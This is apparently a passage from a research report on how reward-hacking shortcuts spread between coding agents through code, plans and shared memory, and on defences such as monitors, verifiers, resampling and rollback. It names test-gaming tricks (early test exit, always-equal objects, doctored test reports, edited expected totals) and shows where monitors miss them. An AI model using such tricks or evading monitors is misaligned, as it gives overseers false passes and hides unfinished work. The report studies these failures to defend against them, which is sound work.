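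Two earlier results are reasons for caution. In Shnaidman's study, retracting a false claim rarely restored normal answers while the conversation stayed in place. Relabelling might do better because it changes the original messages instead of adding a retraction after them. Vaid's result is harder to discount, because even in the experiment where a reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw a teammate's cheat in the shared record cheated too.

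The difference may be that Vaid's agents could use what they read. They faced a test that they could pass only by cheating, and the rejected cheat showed them how. Reckless financial advice does not help a model answer a question about loneliness. Liu and colleagues also tested questions on the same topic as the harmful text, using documents retrieved by a search. When the prompt presented the documents as behaviour to continue, unsafe answers rose from 1.0% to 18.8% for finance and from 2.6% to 54.5% for sports. The framing mattered there too, but the model still had nothing to gain from following bad advice.

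A label can therefore probably stop the agent from treating a shortcut as an example, but the agent still knows that the shortcut works. From the note about step 40, it learns that it can edit the tests. A safer note would describe the damage and leave out the method: "The expected total in the invoice test is wrong. It should be 107.50." If someone has already restored the test file, the agent doesn't need a note, and the harness can delete the step-40 messages.

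## Experiments on spread through code, plans and shared memory

Scrubbing clears one agent's context, but a shortcut can also survive in code and notes that other agents read. Hu and colleagues measured how readily coding agents pick up shortcuts this way. They trained two small models to cheat, showed those models' output to fourteen others that had not been trained to cheat, and counted how often the fourteen cheated on new problems.

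### Telling a shortcut from a solution

The tasks were hard competitive-programming problems. An agent submits a main file and optional extra files, and a standard Python testing tool runs up to ten tests. Hu and colleagues call this evaluator leaky because the tool runs the agent's code and loads its extra files during grading, so a submission can interfere with its own grade. They looked for three tricks: stopping the tests before they record a failure, returning an object that counts as equal to any answer, and altering the test report.

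A second, strict evaluator does without the testing tool. It calls the agent's function directly in a separate process and compares the output with the right answer as text. None of the three tricks works there. A submission $s$ counts as a confirmed hack if

$$D(s) \neq \varnothing, \qquad E_{\text{leaky}}(s) = 1, \qquad E_{\text{strict}}(s) = 0$$

where $D(s)$ is the set of tricks that an automatic search finds in the code, and 1 and 0 stand for pass and fail. All three conditions are necessary. Code that contains a trick may never run it, or may solve the problem anyway, and an honest solution can fail the strict evaluator for an unrelated reason. The researchers inspected 400 confirmed hacks by hand and agreed with the label every time. The rule misses other shortcuts, such as writing the expected answers into the code, so the rates below probably understate cheating as a whole.

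The researchers produced the two cheating models by first training them on invented documents that described the tricks as misconduct. After some ordinary instruction training, they rewarded the models for passing the leaky evaluator. The instructions in this last stage didn't mention cheating, but both models learned to do it. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly added a file that altered the test report, and Gemma-3-12B mostly stopped the tests early.

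### Copying from a teammate's code

In the simplest experiment, a clean model read three, five or ten of a cheating model's passing submissions and then wrote code for a different problem. The prompt described the submissions as teammates' solutions that had passed the automatic tests. With ten submissions from the Qwen model, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its own submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The Gemma model's trick spread less, with rates of 18.6%, 14.7% and 0%.

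Hu and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model's extra file looks like part of a team's normal test setup, whereas a bare command to stop the program looks out of place. If so, some models may have copied the file without realising that it was a cheat. The next agent inherits a false pass whether or not the copying was deliberate, but the difference matters for prevention, because an agent that copies a trick by mistake might stop if someone explained what the file does.

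The cheating code itself caused the spread. Clean models almost never cheated (2.1% at most) after reading passing submissions from models that had received only the document training or only the rewards. A Gemma model with none of the special training, when prompted to cheat, produced early-exit hacks about as often as the trained one, and its hacks spread at a similar rate. The first agent's reason for cheating therefore seems to matter little.

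The experiment doesn't fully separate contagion from discovery. Nobody gave the clean models a neutral description of the tricks, so we can't tell whether the references taught them a method or made one they already knew seem acceptable.

### Retrying after a failure

GPT-5.5 cheated in 0.4% of single attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.8%. In another experiment, a model whose first submission failed saw the test errors and could try again for up to eight rounds, with the cheating references still in its context. GPT-5.5 then cheated on 24.9% of the problems it had initially failed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 19.2%.

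These figures exclude every problem on which the first submission passed, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.7's rate fell to 17.9%, probably because it had already cheated successfully on most problems and those were excluded.

Repeated failure alone probably doesn't explain the increase. In a related experiment, coding models worked from an honest model's plans and could retry up to 16 times, and none used the tricks on more than 1% of problems. That experiment didn't include GPT-5.5, but the other models rarely cheated this way after repeated failure unless they had seen an example. In the invoicing case, the refunds agent might read the doctored test and ignore it, then copy the method a day later when one of its own tests keeps failing. A check on its first few actions would miss this.

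### Plans and shared memory

Hu and colleagues also had the cheating models write plans in ordinary language for clean models to carry out. Neither cheating model had been trained to write plans, yet 68% of the Qwen model's plans included an instruction to add the file that altered the test report, and the instruction was nearly always open.

Some models that ignored cheating code followed cheating plans. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B never cheated after reading ten submissions, but it cheated on 12.9% of problems when it received a plan, and on 37.2% when the planner could revise the plan after each failure. The prompt told the coders to implement the plan, so they were partly just following instructions. A handoff note that tells the next agent what to do may therefore be riskier for these models than old code in the folder.

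In the shared-memory experiment, a cheating model and a clean one solved the same new problem in each of 12 rounds. After each round, the software saved both submissions and their test results to a memory that the clean model could read. As the clean model, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 28.7% of its submissions, well below its rate with ten references, perhaps because the memory started empty and later held failures and honest work as well as cheating.

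The table gives the percentage of submissions or problems on which each clean model cheated when the Qwen model was the source. The second column of figures covers only problems the model had failed at first. In the plan column, each model had one attempt.

| Clean model | Ten code references | Retries after a failure | Plan | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 17.9 | 6.4 | 28.7 |
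| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 80.6 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 44.4 | 0.2 | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 19.2 | 10.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 24.9 | Not tested | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 12.9 | 0.0 |

No model in the table resisted every route. A company that tested its agents only with code references would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B were immune.

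### Chains that continue without the source

Hu and colleagues tested whether a shortcut persists after the agent that introduced it has gone. They built chains of six clean agents, all running the same model. The first agent read submissions from a cheating model. Each later agent read only passing submissions by the agent before it, always on other problems. Each handover therefore resembled a context reset that removes the old conversation but keeps the code.

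Across all 163 problems, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks from one agent to the next. The results differed on hard problems, defined as those that a given model solved honestly in at most four of eight attempts. In the chains that began with the Qwen model, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 kept cheating at high rates long after the Qwen model had left. The Gemma model's weaker trick even spread among the Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, where its share of passing submissions rose sharply between the second and third agents and then stayed high.

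Later agents put the command that stops the tests inside otherwise normal-looking code and added comments to justify it. Claude Opus 4.8 judged these justifications to be more common and more persuasive later in the chain.

The researchers then showed the sixth agent's code to clean models from outside the chain. With ten references, Qwen3-235B cheated in 87.1% of its submissions, compared with 15.6% after reading the Gemma model's original code. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 18.6% to 43.8%, though GPT-5.5's reached only 1.4%. This may be a kind of natural selection, in which later agents copy the versions they find convincing. If so, a shortcut that has passed through several agents is more dangerous than a new one, and a search for the original code may not find it.

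### The propagation factor

Whether a rare shortcut spreads or dies out depends on three quantities. Suppose a small share $x_t$ of the passing submissions at handover $t$ are hacks, and the next agent reads $k$ of them, chosen at random from all the passing submissions. The chance that exactly one is a hack is about $k x_t$, and the chance of two or more is negligible.

Let $\theta_1$ be the probability that an agent produces a confirmed hack after reading exactly one. Let $u_0$ be the probability that it passes the leaky evaluator without one after reading none. The agent then produces hacks at a rate of about $k\theta_1 x_t$ and other passing submissions at a rate of about $u_0$. Since hacks are still rare, their share of what the next agent might read is

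$$x_{t+1} \approx \frac{k\theta_1 x_t}{u_0} = R\,x_t, \qquad R = \frac{k\theta_1}{u_0}$$

$R$ is the propagation factor. With five references ($k = 5$) and a 10% chance of copying a single hack ($\theta_1 = 0.1$), $k\theta_1 = 0.5$. If the agent passes honestly in 40% of attempts, $R = 0.5/0.4 = 1.25$ and the hacks spread. If it passes honestly in 80%, $R = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and they die out. If hacks start at a 1% share, six handovers would raise that share to about 3.8% in the first case and reduce it to 0.06% in the second.

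Hacks spread more easily on hard tasks because agents share only submissions that pass the tests. A hack passes however hard the problem is, while an honest attempt at a hard problem often fails. A hundred attempts add about 80 honest references when $u_0 = 0.8$ but only about 40 when $u_0 = 0.4$, so the same number of hacks makes up roughly twice the share of references. Difficulty may also raise $\theta_1$ by making the hack more tempting.

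Another experiment fits this explanation. A clean model saw four candidate solutions, one of them from a cheating model, and wrote the team's final answer. If at least one of the other three had passed the tests, the final answer was a hack less than 1% of the time. If none had, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a hack on 34.5% of problems and Claude Opus 4.7 on 23.1%, with the Qwen model again supplying the hacks. Something similar happened in July 2026, when agents in a cybersecurity evaluation used shared infrastructure as a message board to help one another cheat. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved.

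Hu and colleagues estimated $R$ for two Gemini models and compared the estimates with what happened in the chains that began with the Gemma model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, the estimate was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hack came with a comment justifying it, and below 1 when it didn't. The hacks multiplied in these chains as the comments became common, but died out in the other cases, where both estimates were below 1.

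To test the role of honest solutions, the researchers mixed solutions that had passed the strict evaluator into the pool from which the next agent's references came. From their estimates of $\theta_1$ and $u_0$, they calculated that hacks should stop increasing when these solutions made up about 53% of all candidates. The hacks spread when none were added, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. At 69%, all three chains had stopped passing on hacks by the third handover. The experiment covered only a few chains of one model, but it suggests that a company could slow a shortcut's spread by adding verified solutions to its code library, even before it has found the bad ones.

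The formula assumes that agents never cheat without an example. If they sometimes do, they will keep introducing new shortcuts, so the share of shortcuts can't fall to zero even when $R$ is below 1. The formula describes handovers between agents, so it applies only by analogy to a chain within one run.

A value of $R$ below 1 also doesn't guarantee that shortcuts will die out once they are common. For example, an agent might cheat only when at least three of its five references are hacks, and otherwise pass honestly 40% of the time. It never copies a hack that appears alone among its references, so $R = 0$. If 20% of the available references are hacks, the share falls to about 13% at the next handover, but if 40% are, it rises to 54%. A partial clean-up could be enough here if it brought the share below the tipping point of about 28%.

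### Self-review and separate verifiers

Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of review on coders that followed the Qwen model's plans. For self-review, they asked each coder to check whether its solution solved the problem or only exploited the tests, and to rewrite it if necessary. Every coder cheated less, but most still cheated sometimes.

One reason for caution about self-review comes from a small Qwen model that learned to cheat under instructions condemning cheating. The model correctly called the tricks hacks when researchers asked about them in general, but when asked about its own use of them, it often described them as safeguards against hacking.

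A separate verifier model, which accepts or rejects each submission, blocked most hacks. But most verifiers accepted more hacks when the prompt also said that all tests had passed. Hacks are designed to pass the tests, so a verifier does better without being told the result. When the researchers sent rejections back to the planner and coder as feedback, several verifiers cut the rate of delivered hacks to zero or almost zero. Even these verifiers rejected some solutions that the researchers had confirmed by hand to be genuine.

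Those wrong rejections cost more than the lost work, because they also remove honest references. Suppose the verifier accepts a share $a_H$ of hacks and a share $a_N$ of other passing submissions, and only accepted ones reach the next agent. The propagation factor becomes

$$R_{\text{gate}} = R\,\frac{a_H}{a_N}$$

A verifier therefore turns growth into decline if $a_H/a_N < 1/R$. One that rejects half of everything at random achieves nothing, since the ratio stays at 1. In terms of the verifier's catch rate $c$ and false alarm rate $f$, the condition is

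$$\frac{1-c}{1-f} < \frac{1}{R}$$

With $R = 1.25$ and no false alarms, the verifier has to catch just over 20% of hacks. With $R = 3.40$ and a false alarm rate of 20%, it has to catch more than 76%, or more than 87% at the upper end of the confidence interval for $R$.

An imperfect verifier can therefore stop a rare shortcut from spreading. But the calculation treats $a_H$ as fixed, and comments that persuade the next coder may also persuade a verifier. A test that the trick can't pass is safer. If no hacks get through, $a_H$ is zero and the next agent's references contain none, whatever the value of $R$. Such a test is easy to write for programming contests, where every problem has known answers, but a five-day database migration doesn't come with a complete set of right answers.

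### How memory gets around a reset

After a context reset, an agent has forgotten that it cheated, but it still reads the code and notes it left behind. Notes alone may do little harm, since they had only a small effect in Vaid's experiment. Cheating code is a more serious problem, because fresh agents in the hard-problem chains kept picking the shortcut up again.

In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the notes contain an explicit goal. The first agent's instructions gave it a harmful aim that it couldn't yet carry out, for example because it lacked a tool or permission. A second agent had normal instructions, an unrelated task and access to the first agent's persistent memory. In one of the 20 scenarios, the aim was to remove a failing test instead of fixing the bug.

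Across ten models, the first agent wrote the aim down and the second acted on it in 58% of runs. The rate was 18% when the first agent's instructions described only its values and it had to work out an aim itself. When the first agent had no such instructions, the second never took the harmful action. Das and colleagues searched for instructions that would produce this behaviour, so the figures don't measure how often agents leave such notes in ordinary use. The results still show that an agent with a clean context and ordinary instructions will often act on a bad note.

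Such notes can stay effective across many sessions. In ten combinations of model and scenario, Das and colleagues inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents. The memory grew substantially in eight of these combinations, and in five of the eight the note remained almost as effective as at the start. In one of the other three, an agent in the eleventh session recognised the note as malicious and added a warning, and later agents stopped acting on the note.

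They also tried two defences on 156 combinations of scenario and model in which the aim had got through in 71% of runs. Having a model screen each note before the software stored it reduced this to 34%. Removing the memory tools reduced it to 11%, and in those runs the agents passed the aim on in ordinary files. Without the tools, the aim failed to spread mainly because the second agent often never opened the file. That would protect the invoicing project less, because a coding agent has to open the code and tests it is working on.

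Screening would also do little about the note "invoice rounding test fixed". The screening model saw only the text of each note, and it did worse when a bad aim looked like an ordinary policy or lesson. Nothing in the invoicing note's wording suggests that it is false, so someone has to compare it with the test file to find out.

A single agent can also learn shortcuts from its own memory without anyone giving it a harmful aim. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that save past actions and the feedback on them, then retrieve similar cases for new tasks. They wrote 40 test cases in which the remembered successes favoured a bad choice, such as an unjustified refund that earned a high customer rating. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made the bad choice in more than 60% of cases, but no model did so without the memories.

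The researchers built most of those memories by hand, but they also let one agent build its own over 100 simulated customer conversations, testing it every ten rounds. Its behavior was steady until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. This is one run of one model, but it looks like a seed shortcut that spread through memory.

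*ANCHOR (2026)* describes this failure as an agent maximising a stand-in for the true reward because of what its memory contains. The way agents choose what to remember can make it worse. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a memory that favours entries from successful tasks does so whether or not those entries are safe, which is also how the leaky evaluator selected code.

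Shao and colleagues told the models to treat memories as references and make their own decisions. On average, this reduced the share of bad choices from 71.8% to 51.4%, so most of the harm from the memories remained. Removing the bad entry or restoring an earlier copy of the memory would be more thorough. For the refund agent, a copy from round 50 would have been free of the shortcut, but a copy from round 60 would have brought it back. Carrying notes across a rollback would also have brought it back.

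## Resampling flagged actions: calculation and tests

Resampling is meant to stop a shortcut before it reaches the code, notes or memory that other agents read. How well it works depends on the monitor's accuracy and on how often the model proposes shortcuts.

### From a flag to a new draw

The harness holds back each proposed action while the monitor gives it a suspicion score. If the score is below a chosen threshold, the harness runs the action. Otherwise, it discards the action and samples another. After a set number of flagged proposals, the harness stops the run or asks a person to decide.

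Resampling only works if the model's output is partly random. If the temperature, which controls this randomness, is set to zero, the model would usually propose the same action again.

In a silent redraw, the agent never learns that the monitor flagged anything, but coding products more often tell the agent about the block. According to Anthropic, Claude Code returns each refusal with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also sends the agent an explanation. About 7% of chats in Cursor's automatic review mode still interrupt the user at least once.

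An explanation is most useful after a false alarm, because the agent can look for another legitimate route instead of proposing the same action again. But the refused proposal stays in the context, which could make the next proposal more or less likely to be a shortcut. A silent redraw leaves the chance of a shortcut unchanged, so its effect is easier to calculate.

Asking a person is a weak last resort if it happens often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands, after experimenters had replaced one command with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected the dangerous command, while Claude Code's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Among testers who had answered 50 or more prompts, about 5% rejected it. A changed expected total would be harder to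 spot than a dangerous command, so the harness should at least show the person the reason for the request.

### How many shortcuts get through

Let $p$ be the chance that a draw is a shortcut, $t$ the monitor's catch rate and $f$ its false alarm rate. Assume that each draw and each verdict is independent of the ones before. A draw is then an accepted shortcut with probability $p(1-t)$ and an accepted legitimate action with probability $(1-p)(1-f)$. The chance that the monitor accepts a draw is the sum,

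$$A = p(1-t) + (1-p)(1-f)$$

If the monitor flags the draw, the process starts again with the same probabilities. Adding up the chances that the first accepted draw comes at attempt 1, 2, 3 and so on, and is a shortcut, gives

$$P = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} (1-A)^{n-1}\,p(1-t) = \frac{p(1-t)}{p(1-t) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

$P$ is the share of accepted actions that are shortcuts, and the expected number of draws is $1/A$. The table shows this calculation for a monitor with $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.02$, in a clean context and in one where an earlier shortcut has made more shortcuts much more likely.

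| | Clean context | Contaminated context |
|---|---|---|
| Draws that are shortcuts ($p$) | 2% | 60% |
| Draws that the monitor flags | 3.6% | 49% |
| Accepted actions that are shortcuts | 0.4% | 23% |
| Expected draws per accepted action | 1.04 | 1.95 |
| Chance of three flags in a row | 1 in 22,000 | 12% |

The same monitor does so much worse in the contaminated context because resampling only changes the odds by a fixed factor:

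$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-t}{1-f}$$

Here the factor is $0.2/0.98$, or about a fifth. It reduces the odds of a shortcut from 1:49 to about 1:240 in the clean context, and from 3:2 to about 3:10 in the contaminated one, where almost one in four actions would still be a shortcut. To get that down to the clean context's 0.4%, the monitor would have to catch about 99.7% of shortcuts.

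We assumed the 60%, but it is below the 70% Vaid measured among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat. If we treat each problem as a single action, our monitor would reduce the 70% to 32%, the rate Vaid found among unmonitored agents that had not seen a cheat.

Resampling is therefore better at preventing a seed shortcut than at containing the ones that follow. Suppose an agent with a clean context reaches 100 steps at which it could take a shortcut. Its chance of taking at least one is 87% without the monitor and 34% with it. But if a shortcut gets through and raises $p$ to 60%, the chance of another within the next ten such steps is 93%, even with the monitor running.

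A jump in the flag rate can reveal the problem. The monitor flags about one draw in 28 in the clean context, where more than half of the flags are false alarms, and one in two in the contaminated context. A harness could respond to such a jump by stopping the redraws and using rollback or scrubbing to lower $p$, provided that the monitor can detect the kind of shortcut that is spreading.

Allowing more redraws doesn't lower $P$. With a limit of $N$ draws, the chance of ending with an accepted shortcut is $P(1-(1-A)^N)$. A higher limit only makes the monitor more likely to accept something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived the same result for correct and incorrect answers and called it a precision ceiling. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had already used this kind of model, with separate success rates for easy and hard tasks.

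Experiments also provide some support. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), researchers paired 12 models as solvers with the same 12 as verifiers. Each solver kept generating solutions until the verifier accepted one, up to ten attempts. The researchers used a single round of verification to predict the gain in accuracy. Their predictions matched the measured gains, more closely with ten attempts than with three. However, the errors were ordinary wrong answers that the solvers had no reason to prefer.

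The formula also suggests that a monitor used for resampling should flag more readily than one that interrupts people. Anthropic's system for Claude Code first runs a fast filter, which caught 93.4% of the actions that overstepped users' wishes and flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage rechecks the flagged actions, which lowers these rates to the 83% and 0.4% given earlier. If the same rates applied to shortcuts in the contaminated context, 20% of accepted actions would be shortcuts with both stages and 10% with the filter alone. Using only the filter would raise the average number of draws per accepted action from 2.0 to 2.5. The extra draws are worthwhile if a false alarm only leads to another draw, but less so if blocking legitimate actions makes the agent fail more of its tasks.

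### Redraws that repeat the same mistake

The formula treats every shortcut as equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that the monitor always accepts a certain kind of shortcut, such as a small change to an expected total. At a step where this is the only shortcut the agent is likely to take, $t$ is zero and the accepted share is $p/(p+(1-p)(1-f))$. In the contaminated context that is 60.5%, slightly more than with no monitor, because the harness discards only legitimate actions.

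This blind spot could grow during a run. Only shortcuts that get past the monitor enter the context, and those are mostly of the kind it misses. If the agent repeats what it sees there, $p$ will rise and $t$ will fall.

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, found such a blind spot. The task was to check a list of orders against delivery records, and the visible score was the share of listed orders marked complete. In 25 scripted runs, an agent raised its score by adding orders to the list and completing those, while some required orders remained unfinished. The monitor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, flagged none of the 25 runs under any of the prompts. It usually noticed the added orders and described them correctly, but it did not count them as manipulation, even when the prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress.

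Asking the same monitor again would not have helped. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates the share of wrong answers among those that pass several checks, when the checks tend to miss the same errors. In one example, half the answers are wrong and each check misses 30% of the wrong ones. Among answers that pass five checks, 0.2% are wrong if the checks are independent and 4.7% if the correlation between them is 0.3.

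More checks cannot remove errors that every check misses. In our contaminated context, two independent checks would reduce shortcuts from 23% of accepted actions to about 6%. But if the monitor always misses the same 20% of shortcuts, the share would stay at 23% or above however often the harness repeated the check.

Han recommends checks that use a different family of models or a different source of evidence. Kezendirane's results partly support this. A much smaller monitor, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged all 25 of the runs that Gemini had missed and none of 25 similar honest failures. However, its explanations all wrongly stated that the agent had removed orders from the list. The monitor would have worked as an alarm, but a person reading its explanations might have dismissed the flags.

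Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Prasad and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judge whether agents had taken shortcuts, and the two models agreed on 93.6% of runs. The researchers then compared the models' verdicts with those of human reviewers, mostly on difficult cases. In 23 cases, the two models agreed and everyone gave a clear answer, and the models matched the human verdict in 18 of those.

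False alarms can cluster too. In *VerifierBench* (2026), language models wrote programs to check agents' work. Programs that rejected every submission for their task produced 88–96% of each model's false rejections. An average false alarm rate of 2% could similarly mean that the monitor flags every legitimate action at one step in 50. Without a limit on redraws, the harness would redraw at such a step until the monitor missed a shortcut, and then run that shortcut. With $p = 0.02$ and $t = 0.8$, the chance of running a shortcut at such a step is 1.2% within three draws and 3.9% within ten, which is a reason to keep the limit low.

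The model's own proposals also vary less than the formula assumes. In an example from Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 27% of a set of competition mathematics problems on an average attempt. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved about a third of the problems. An agent may likewise propose a shortcut nearly every time at a few steps and almost never elsewhere. Redrawing would then help least at those few steps, where it is most needed, because nearly every new proposal would also be a shortcut.

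### How accurate monitors are

A catch rate of 80% with 2% false alarms is plausible for a current monitor, but the measured rates depend heavily on the setting.

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,632 runs in which agents cheated on command-line tasks after prompts told them to look for ways to do so. GPT-5.4 scored these runs and 2,352 legitimate ones. With the threshold set to give 5% false alarms, it caught 82% of the cheats when it could read the agent's reasoning. It caught 62% when the researchers rewrote the reasoning to remove any mention of cheating, and 44% when it saw only the actions and their results. Much of the 82% therefore came from agents writing openly about what they were doing, which an agent may not do when nobody has asked it to cheat.

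Anthropic found the opposite when monitoring for actions that overstep a user's wishes. Its monitor did better when it couldn't see the agent's messages or the tool results, perhaps because the agent's explanations could no longer influence it. For shortcuts, showing the monitor the agent's reasoning may be worth that risk, since an edit to a test file often looks the same whether it is maintenance or cheating.

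Kezendirane tested whether monitors can distinguish cheating from honest failure, in 60 runs by a small agent that often got the order task wrong. Gemini caught 9 of 14 cheats and flagged 1 of 35 honest failures. The small Llama monitor caught 4 cheats and flagged no honest failures with one prompt, but caught 13 and flagged 20 with another. A simple program with two rules caught all 14 cheats and flagged one honest failure, but its rules were written for two tricks known in advance. It caught none of the runs with extra orders.

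*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures. Its monitor combines features of the finished code with the internal states of the agent's model, which are the numbers the model computes while generating text. The monitor caught 99% of shortcuts with 1% false alarms and took about 8 milliseconds. A version that uses only the internal states can score a response before the model has finished it, so a harness could stop a bad response early. But the agent was a small model, Qwen3-8B, working on short programming problems for at most three turns, and its prompts told it to pass the tests by any means necessary. Also, a company that uses a model through someone else's service usually can't read the model's internal states.

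The table uses four of these measurements in the formula. The tests measured whole runs rather than single actions, so the last two columns are only rough estimates.

| Monitor | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Accepted shortcuts, clean ($p$ = 2%) | Accepted shortcuts, contaminated ($p$ = 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states and finished code, Qwen3-8B | 99% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4, reading the agent's reasoning | 82% | 5% | 0.4% | 22% |
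| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, order task | 64% | 3% | 0.7% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, reading only actions and results | 44% | 5% | 1.2% | 47% |

Resampling requires judging a single action before it runs. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest measurement, HackBench, which tests how well monitors find the exact cheating commands in 169 long machine-learning research runs. Agents produced the cheats in 41 of the runs, and the researchers had a model insert them into the other 128. The median run has 264 commands, one of which is a cheat. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the cheating commands in an average run, and 70% of the commands it flagged were cheats.

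Even this test is easier than resampling in one respect, because the monitors read the whole run, including what happened after the cheat. Every run also contained at least one cheat, so the test doesn't show how often a monitor would flag commands in an honest run.

A long history may itself make a monitor more likely to miss dangerous actions. Kezendirane cites a study by Martin and Roger in which leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity (a token is a word or part of one). But Anthropic found that Claude Code's check blocked planted dangerous commands equally well early and late in its testers' sessions. That check reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which keeps its input short, and the planted commands were not subtle. For a run of several days, it would be sensible to give the monitor the task,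 the proposed action and the relevant files instead of the full history.

Monitors can also do worse against deliberate attempts to evade them. In one set of tests using such attempts, Anthropic strengthened its system and reduced the system's miss rate from 12% to 7%.

### A million steps without an error

The most impressive demonstration of discarding and redrawing involves honest errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. Their system made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

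The system made a separate request to the model for each move. The request contained a general strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. The system discarded any reply longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and sampled another. It kept sampling until one answer had appeared three more times than any other.

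At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, roughly what the researchers measured for short replies, a single reply per move would have practically no chance of getting through a million moves. Let $q$ be the chance that a valid reply is correct. If one wrong answer competes with the right one and the winner needs a lead of $k$ votes, the right one wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^k}$$

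With $q = 0.999$ and $k = 3$, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a billion. The expected cost of the whole task is approximately

$$\frac{c\,s\,k}{v\,(2q-1)}$$

where $c$ is the cost of one reply, $s$ the number of moves and $v$ the share of replies that the system doesn't discard. If it discards few of them, this comes to just over three replies per move. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of $s$, so a much longer task would need only a slightly larger lead.

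The rule discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, without checking whether the move was right. Length was a useful warning sign, because replies of more than about 700 tokens were correct only around 90% of the time. These long replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much. Discarding them and the badly formatted ones mainly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Some moves remained unusually difficult, and one took 18 rounds.

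These results show that redrawing can keep a very long task free of errors when the model is usually right at every step. The design also helped the model stay accurate. Each request started with a fresh context with no earlier replies, so a mistake at one move could not make the model more error-prone at the next, which did happen in the running-total experiments of Sinha and colleagues. The researchers also supplied the strategy, whereas an agent migrating a database has to work out its own.

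Voting would make matters worse in a contaminated context. If 60% of proposals are the same shortcut and 40% are the same legitimate action, a vote that requires a lead of three chooses the shortcut 77% of the time. A monitor can reverse this effect by removing enough shortcuts before the vote. With our monitor, 23% of accepted proposals are shortcuts. A vote among the accepted proposals would choose the shortcut about 3% of the time and would take about ten draws per action.

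That calculation assumes that all legitimate proposals are identical, which is true of moves in a puzzle but seldom of code. Two correct repairs to the rounding in the invoicing service would rarely match word for word, but two edits that change 107.50 to 107.49 would, so a vote that counted only exact matches would favour the shortcut. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could decide which answers are equivalent, but that model would have its own errors and blind spots.

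## Trials of rollback and restart

Resampling can't undo a shortcut that has already run, but a rollback can remove it from both the files and the context. Two trials from 2026 found that rollback often helps agents recover from ordinary mistakes. Both measured whether the agent completed its task but didn't count shortcuts after the rollback, so they are evidence that the mechanism works, but not that it stops shortcuts from spreading.

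### Restoring files and context together

AgentRewind, the system that Zhuang and colleagues built, records every model reply and tool result, and saves the state of the working folder alongside each one. When the agent decides to go back, the system lists up to 80 earlier points. The agent picks one and writes a note for its earlier self. The system then ends the current process, restores the files and starts a new process with the context from the same moment. If the agent goes back from step $T$ to step $k$, the run changes as follows:

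$$(c_T, s_T) \;\to\; (\text{Inject}(c_k, M),\; s_k)$$

Here $M$ contains all the notes from abandoned attempts, and the system inserts these notes into the old context. It reads the replies and results from before step $k$ from its log, so it doesn't rerun those commands.

A complete restore is harder when programs are running. If the harness restores the invoicing service's code while the service is running, the service may keep using the discarded version, which is still in memory. AgentRewind restores only files. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also restores the memory of running programs, because a program's memory and its files can otherwise be inconsistent.

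AgentRewind can also miss changes recorded in Git, the standard tool for recording versions of code. Git keeps its history in a hidden folder, and AgentRewind does not rewind this folder if it is at the top level of the working folder. If the invoicing agent committed its altered test to such a repository, a rewind would restore the test file, but the agent could still find the alteration in the project's history.

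A rollback also requires three decisions: when to return, how far back to go, and what knowledge to carry over.

### The AgentRewind trial

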